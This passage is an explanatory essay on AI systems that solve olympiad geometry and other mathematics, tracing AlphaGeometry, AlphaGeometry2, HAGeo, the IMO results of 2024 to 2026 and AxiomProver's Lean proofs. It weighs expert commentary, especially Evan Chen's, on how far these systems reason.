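AlphaGeometry's successor, AlphaGeometry2, kept to classical rules. Chervonyi and colleagues translated all the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 into 50 tasks, splitting some problems in two. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the tasks (84%), compared with 27 for the original. AlphaGeometry2's proofs also list some of the checks that AlphaGeometry had relied on the drawing for, such as whether two points are distinct.

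DeepMind reports that its own geometry experts and IMO medallists, whom it does not name, see "superhuman creativity" in many of the solutions. Their praise is weaker evidence than the examples. For Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO, where contestants would typically use trigonometry or complex numbers, the program added a single point E on the line from B to the triangle's incentre, with a right angle AEB, which produced the similar triangles it needed. Joseph Myers, who had criticised the missing conditions in AlphaGeometry's proofs, gave the solution all 7 marks.

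By the standard implied in Chen's 2024 comment, AlphaGeometry2's proof of Problem 3 of 2014 is cleaner than his own. In a 2016 post, Chen explained that he first reinterpreted the problem's two awkward-looking angle conditions as facts about where the centres of certain circles lie. He then used the angle bisector theorem and finished with trigonometry, and he called the result "not elegant". AlphaGeometry2 used the same facts about the centres, but it added four reflected points and completed the proof by chasing angles.

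AlphaGeometry2's proof of a problem shortlisted for the 2009 IMO is a borderline case under that standard. The problem is to prove that a triangle ABC with incentre I is equilateral if the incentres of triangles BIC, CIA and AIB form an equilateral triangle. Chervonyi and colleagues knew of only computational solutions or proofs by contradiction. AlphaGeometry2's proof uses only angles and ratios, and they call it elegant. But it needed 13 extra points, most of them centres of circles that few people would think of drawing, so a student could check every line and still have no idea how anyone would find the proof.

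A program can find unusual points without a language model. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that a method with no neural network beat AlphaGeometry on AlphaGeometry's own 30 problems. The method adds points, such as intersections of lines and circles, that have promising properties in a numerical drawing. The paper also reports that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 announced proofs is wrong.

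The small toolkit does make some problems harder to solve. Two of the IMO problems that AlphaGeometry2 failed to solve, Problem 6 of 2018 and Problem 6 of 2023, involve techniques such as inversion, projective geometry or radical axes, which its engine lacks. Chervonyi and colleagues think the program could solve them without these techniques in principle, but would need longer proofs and more added points.

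## What the praise did and did not say about AI reasoning

DeepMind drew a much broader conclusion from AlphaGeometry than Chen did. Trinh and Luong wrote that the program demonstrates "AI's growing ability to reason logically, and to discover and verify new knowledge", and called olympiad geometry a milestone on the way to more general AI systems. Chen's comment on the same page is about the proofs themselves. He made no claim about general reasoning, research mathematics, or the pace or risks of AI progress.

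Chen's phrase "just as students do" described the rules in the proofs. It may still encourage readers to infer from student-like proofs that the program reasons like a student, and that this ability might carry over to other subjects.

### From the proof to the search behind it

A written proof is a poor record of how anyone found it. Students leave out their false starts, and AlphaGeometry's proofs leave out far more. Its search isn't selective, but the finished proof looks selective because traceback keeps only the few derived facts that the goal depends on.

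The language model's suggestions are the likeliest place to find something like a student's insight. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the program to see how much each contributes:

| Version | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules alone (DD) | 7 |
| Whole engine (DD + AR), no added points | 14 |
| Engine with human-designed heuristics for adding points | 18 |
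| AlphaGeometry keeping 8 sequences of constructions, not 512 | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without training on all 100 million theorems | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without extra training on the 9 million with added points | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine alone accounts for 14 of the 25 solutions, so only the other 11 depend on the language model. A search 64 times narrower loses only four problems, so the model often ranks a useful point near the top of its list. The human-designed heuristics solved only 18 problems, even with 250 parallel workers running for an hour and a half. On an easier set of 231 problems from textbooks, regional contests and other sources, the gap was smaller, with AlphaGeometry solving 98.7% and the heuristics 92.2%.

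*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, by Boyan Duan and colleagues (December 2025), presents HAGeo, a method that solves 28 of the 30 problems on ordinary processors without a neural network. Adding points at random was enough to solve 25. The earlier results seemed to show that a program has to learn where to put the extra points, but HAGeo casts doubt on that.

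HAGeo prioritises points that land on an existing line or circle without an obvious reason. For example, if the altitudes of triangle ABC meet at H and the figure includes the nine-point circle, the midpoint of AH would be a candidate to add because it lies on that circle. The heuristics in DeepMind's comparison were fixed templates, such as adding the midpoint of AD whenever the figure contains the midpoints of AB and CD.

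The two systems differ in more than whether their suggestions are learned, because HAGeo also has a better engine. That engine averages 1.75 seconds on these problems, against 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's, and can handle one point defined in two ways. AlphaGeometry's model was also doing more than guessing, since random guesses would probably do badly with only eight sequences. But HAGeo shows that a program can solve these problems without anything much like a student's insight. The problems are also fairly easy for olympiad geometry, with a user-rated average difficulty of 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7.

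None of these experiments tests whether the ability carries over to other subjects. AlphaGeometry couldn't attempt the other four problems on an olympiad paper, and a person had to translate the geometry problems for it. If "reason logically" means drawing conclusions by rule, the phrase describes the engine well, but researchers have been writing geometry provers since 1959. Trinh and Luong had a stronger argument for generality in their training method, which needs no human proofs and which they hoped would help in other fields.

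### Other experts in January 2024

The Fields medallist Ngô Bảo Châu also commented on DeepMind's page. He said it made sense that AI researchers had tried IMO geometry first, because finding a solution is "a little bit like chess", with few sensible moves at each step, but he still found it stunning that they had made it work. Trinh and Luong emphasised that there are infinitely many possible constructions. Both descriptions can be true, though the success of random points suggests that Ngô was right that the search is manageable. His comparison also suggests some caution about inferring broader reasoning ability, because chess programs have long beaten every human player without being able to reason about anything else.

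Stanislas Dehaene said that the program sees nothing of its figures, a remark IFLScience repeated. This best describes the language model, which receives the problem as a string of text. A student looks at the diagram and notices that three points seem to lie on a line, so even when their proofs match, the student and the program probably found them differently.

Maginative's article *Google DeepMind's AI Masters Geometry at the Highest Levels* described geometry as requiring "an intuitive mastery of spatial relationships" and placed this mastery at the core of higher-level reasoning. AlphaGeometry's score is evidence that a program can solve olympiad geometry problems without it, though people may well need it.

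Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, called the results "stunning and breathtaking", according to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *AI at the Olympiad*. The institute's own scientists were more cautious. Yang-Hui He pointed to the amount of mathematical knowledge the program must have access to. This is fair if it refers to the 100 million theorems the program trained on, but the program has fewer rules to work with than a good contestant. Mikhail Burtsev said the "steeper challenge" would be to answer an open question by discovering new mathematics. Chen's praise is compatible with these reservations.

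### Insight, answers and pattern-matching

Chen wrote more directly about what mathematics problems test in *FrontierMath*, a post he published as vEnhance in November 2024 about a benchmark of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. He wrote that contest organisers usually want problems that require creative insight, take little work to finish once the solver has the idea, and rely on no specialised knowledge. The benchmark keeps the first requirement and reverses the other two, because an AI system can run code and look things up.

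AlphaGeometry divides the work in a similar way, with the language model in the role of insight and the engine in that of implementation.

The FrontierMath post also explains when a short answer can replace a proof. Many IMO problems have no final answer, and those that do usually have one that is easy to guess but hard to prove, so someone has to read the argument. If the solver has a computer, a problem setter can ask for a number that is very hard to find without the right algorithm. Chen called this an imperfect replacement for a proof, but thought the organisers had been ruthless about rejecting problems with guessable answers. Asking for a number wouldn't help with AlphaGeometry's problems, which state a fact and ask for a proof of it.

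Chen still prefers that students write proofs. In *American Masters in Mathematics 2026* (2026), he announced a new contest and promised that human reviewers would read what contestants wrote. He said this allowed better problems than a contest marked only on numerical answers.

In *Don't be GPT-3*, a June 2026 post filed under drafts on his blog, Chen uses early language models as a warning to beginners. His example problem is to prove that if cos θ is an integer, then so is sin θ. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so cos θ must be −1, 0 or 1, which makes θ a multiple of 90 degrees and sin θ an integer. Chen recalls that language models of around 2020 would often write sin²θ = 1 − cos²θ and then digress into Pythagorean triples, the whole-number sides of right-angled triangles.

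The identity itself is fine, and anyone who has noticed that cos θ has only three possible values can use it to finish the problem in one line. But Chen complains that the models focused so heavily on matching the trigonometric functions to something familiar that they stopped thinking.

Chen mainly criticizes students, though. He describes some who reach for a favourite inequality because a condition has a certain shape, and says a staggering number of students tried to prove a false statement on a 2016 US selection test. If students can write mathematics without thinking, proofs like theirs don't show that a program thinks. AlphaGeometry's language model may well be matching patterns too, but its engine makes the deductions.

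### From silver to full marks

Six months after AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that two programs had together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 IMO, the standard of a silver medallist. AlphaProof wrote formal proofs and AlphaGeometry2 handled geometry, with machine checking still central to the result. The programs needed two to three days, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026), while contestants get nine hours.

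General-purpose language models seemed much weaker at proofs. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, from just before the 2025 contest, explained that these models trained heavily on problems with short answers, whereas IMO markers look for a rigorous argument. The best of these models could solve two of the six problems on that year's US olympiad.

Within weeks, language models had reached gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). An advanced version of Google's Gemini scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 IMO with proofs in ordinary language. In a report in Dawn, Dolinar said the graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". This is close to what Chen meant by "clean", but the proofs were not machine-verifiable in the sense he had praised. Wilkins (2025), in *AIs score top marks in mathematics*, noted the concern about verifying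 results in natural language.

People therefore had to do the checking, and sometimes did it casually. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes AI company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark solutions on the spot. Chen had also marked AlphaGeometry's four proofs without the usual IMO procedure, but a computer had checked their steps as well.

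Chen marked contestants' papers as a coordinator in 2024 and 2025. Writing as vEnhance in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025), he commented briefly on the AI results and said he was not an AI expert. He was impressed by how far language models had come in a year, and noted that AlphaProof's result had been Lean-based. He had praised AlphaGeometry in 2024 for avoiding the need for human checks, but the systems he praised in 2025 still needed them, although they were now right much more often.

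Chen was less keen on the medals, and called comparisons between people and computers "more distracting than helpful". The 2025 olympiad paper shows why. Chen woke at 5 a.m. and had solved Problem 3 by 6, although he normally considers himself lucky to solve a Problem 3 within four and a half hours. The first five problems were surprisingly accessible, and 45 contestants tied on 35 points, the same score as Gemini. Problem 6, about covering a 2025 by 2025 grid with rectangular tiles, was very hard. As far as Chen knew, no existing model could even find the best arrangement of tiles, let alone prove that it was the best.

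Chen also rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on his MOHS scale, with IMO ratings going back to 2000. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used these ratings to argue that observers had learned little from the gold medals. An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but by Chen's ratings the 2025 exam had only one hard problem. A system could therefore score 35 points without solving a hard problem, and the exam gave little information about what AI could do between the easier problems and the hard one. The ratings are one expert's judgment, but Chen didn't devise them to make a point about AI.

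That objection became much weaker in 2026. AFP reported in July that Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, had each scored full marks at the IMO. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so. After the contestants had finished, the companies received the problems and had to submit solutions within a time limit. The investor Deedy Das then tried the problems on four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, and reported that each scored 42 out of 42. With so many perfect scores, the IMO can no longer show which of the strongest systems is better.

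### Machine-checked proofs and readable papers

*What I'm up to now*, dated 15 June 2026, lists Chen as a mathematics consultant for Axiom Math, where he works with his former mentor Ken Ono. Physics Today's *Q&A* describes Axiom as one of several companies building AI tools to verify proofs. In a footnote to his own page, Chen says he is most interested in formalisation, rather than feeding contest problems to language models for "medal-bragging". He thinks it would be "pretty cool" to make Lean practical for verifying and digitising proofs. His job gives him a professional interest in this view, but he had already singled out machine-verifiable structure in his January 2024 comment on AlphaGeometry.

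Axiom's system, AxiomProver, writes hard-to-read proofs in Lean. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026) reports that it proved a new theorem about Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears throughout number theory. The theorem is that almost every prime p divides none of the numerators in an initial stretch of the sequence, whose length is a little under the square root of p. AxiomProver received only the statement in ordinary language and had no human help.

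The product of the first m numerators has at most a constant times m² different prime factors, so at most that many primes can divide any of the numerators. For large X, the theorem takes m slightly below √X, small enough that m² is a vanishing share of the roughly X/log X primes up to X.

AxiomProver's proof runs to about 3,500 lines of code. More than 1,000 of them establish a bound that the paper gets by citing a classical theorem. Chen and colleagues explain that Lean requires all the "obvious" bookkeeping and that the program often takes the route that suits the software library instead of the most illuminating one. The human authors had to work through the code, reconstruct its ideas and write a separate account for readers. AlphaGeometry's proofs could be both checked by machine and read by people because they used a small set of familiar rules and relied on the drawing for questions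 of position.

A second paper, *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials* (Chen, Ono and Zhang, 2026), proved six of ten conjectures that four other mathematicians had published. The conjectures concern polynomials that arise from partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum. AxiomProver produced Lean proofs of the same six and found that another conjecture was false as printed. That conjecture implied that, in certain lists of coefficients, the square of each term is at least the product of its two neighbours. One of the lists begins 4, 10, 18, 18, 20, 18. The second 18 breaks the rule, because 18² is 324 and 18 × 20 is 360. The four mathematicians replied that they had meant to exclude this small case, and the corrected version remains open.

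Both papers meet the challenge Burtsev set in 2024 because they settle questions that had no known answer, though the first used methods that specialists would consider standard. Chen and colleagues put the formal proofs in an appendix, which they say mathematicians with no interest in automated proving can safely ignore. Ono told Axios (*AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026) that Axiom wants to pair human-readable proofs with machine-checkable ones in journals.

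Ono and Jujian Zhang kept to this division in an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026), a paper from November. They write that Lean files have to pass a type-checker, while a paper in natural language is meant to convey ideas to human readers. AxiomProver worked on three tasks related to the paper, and people wrote the text without AI.
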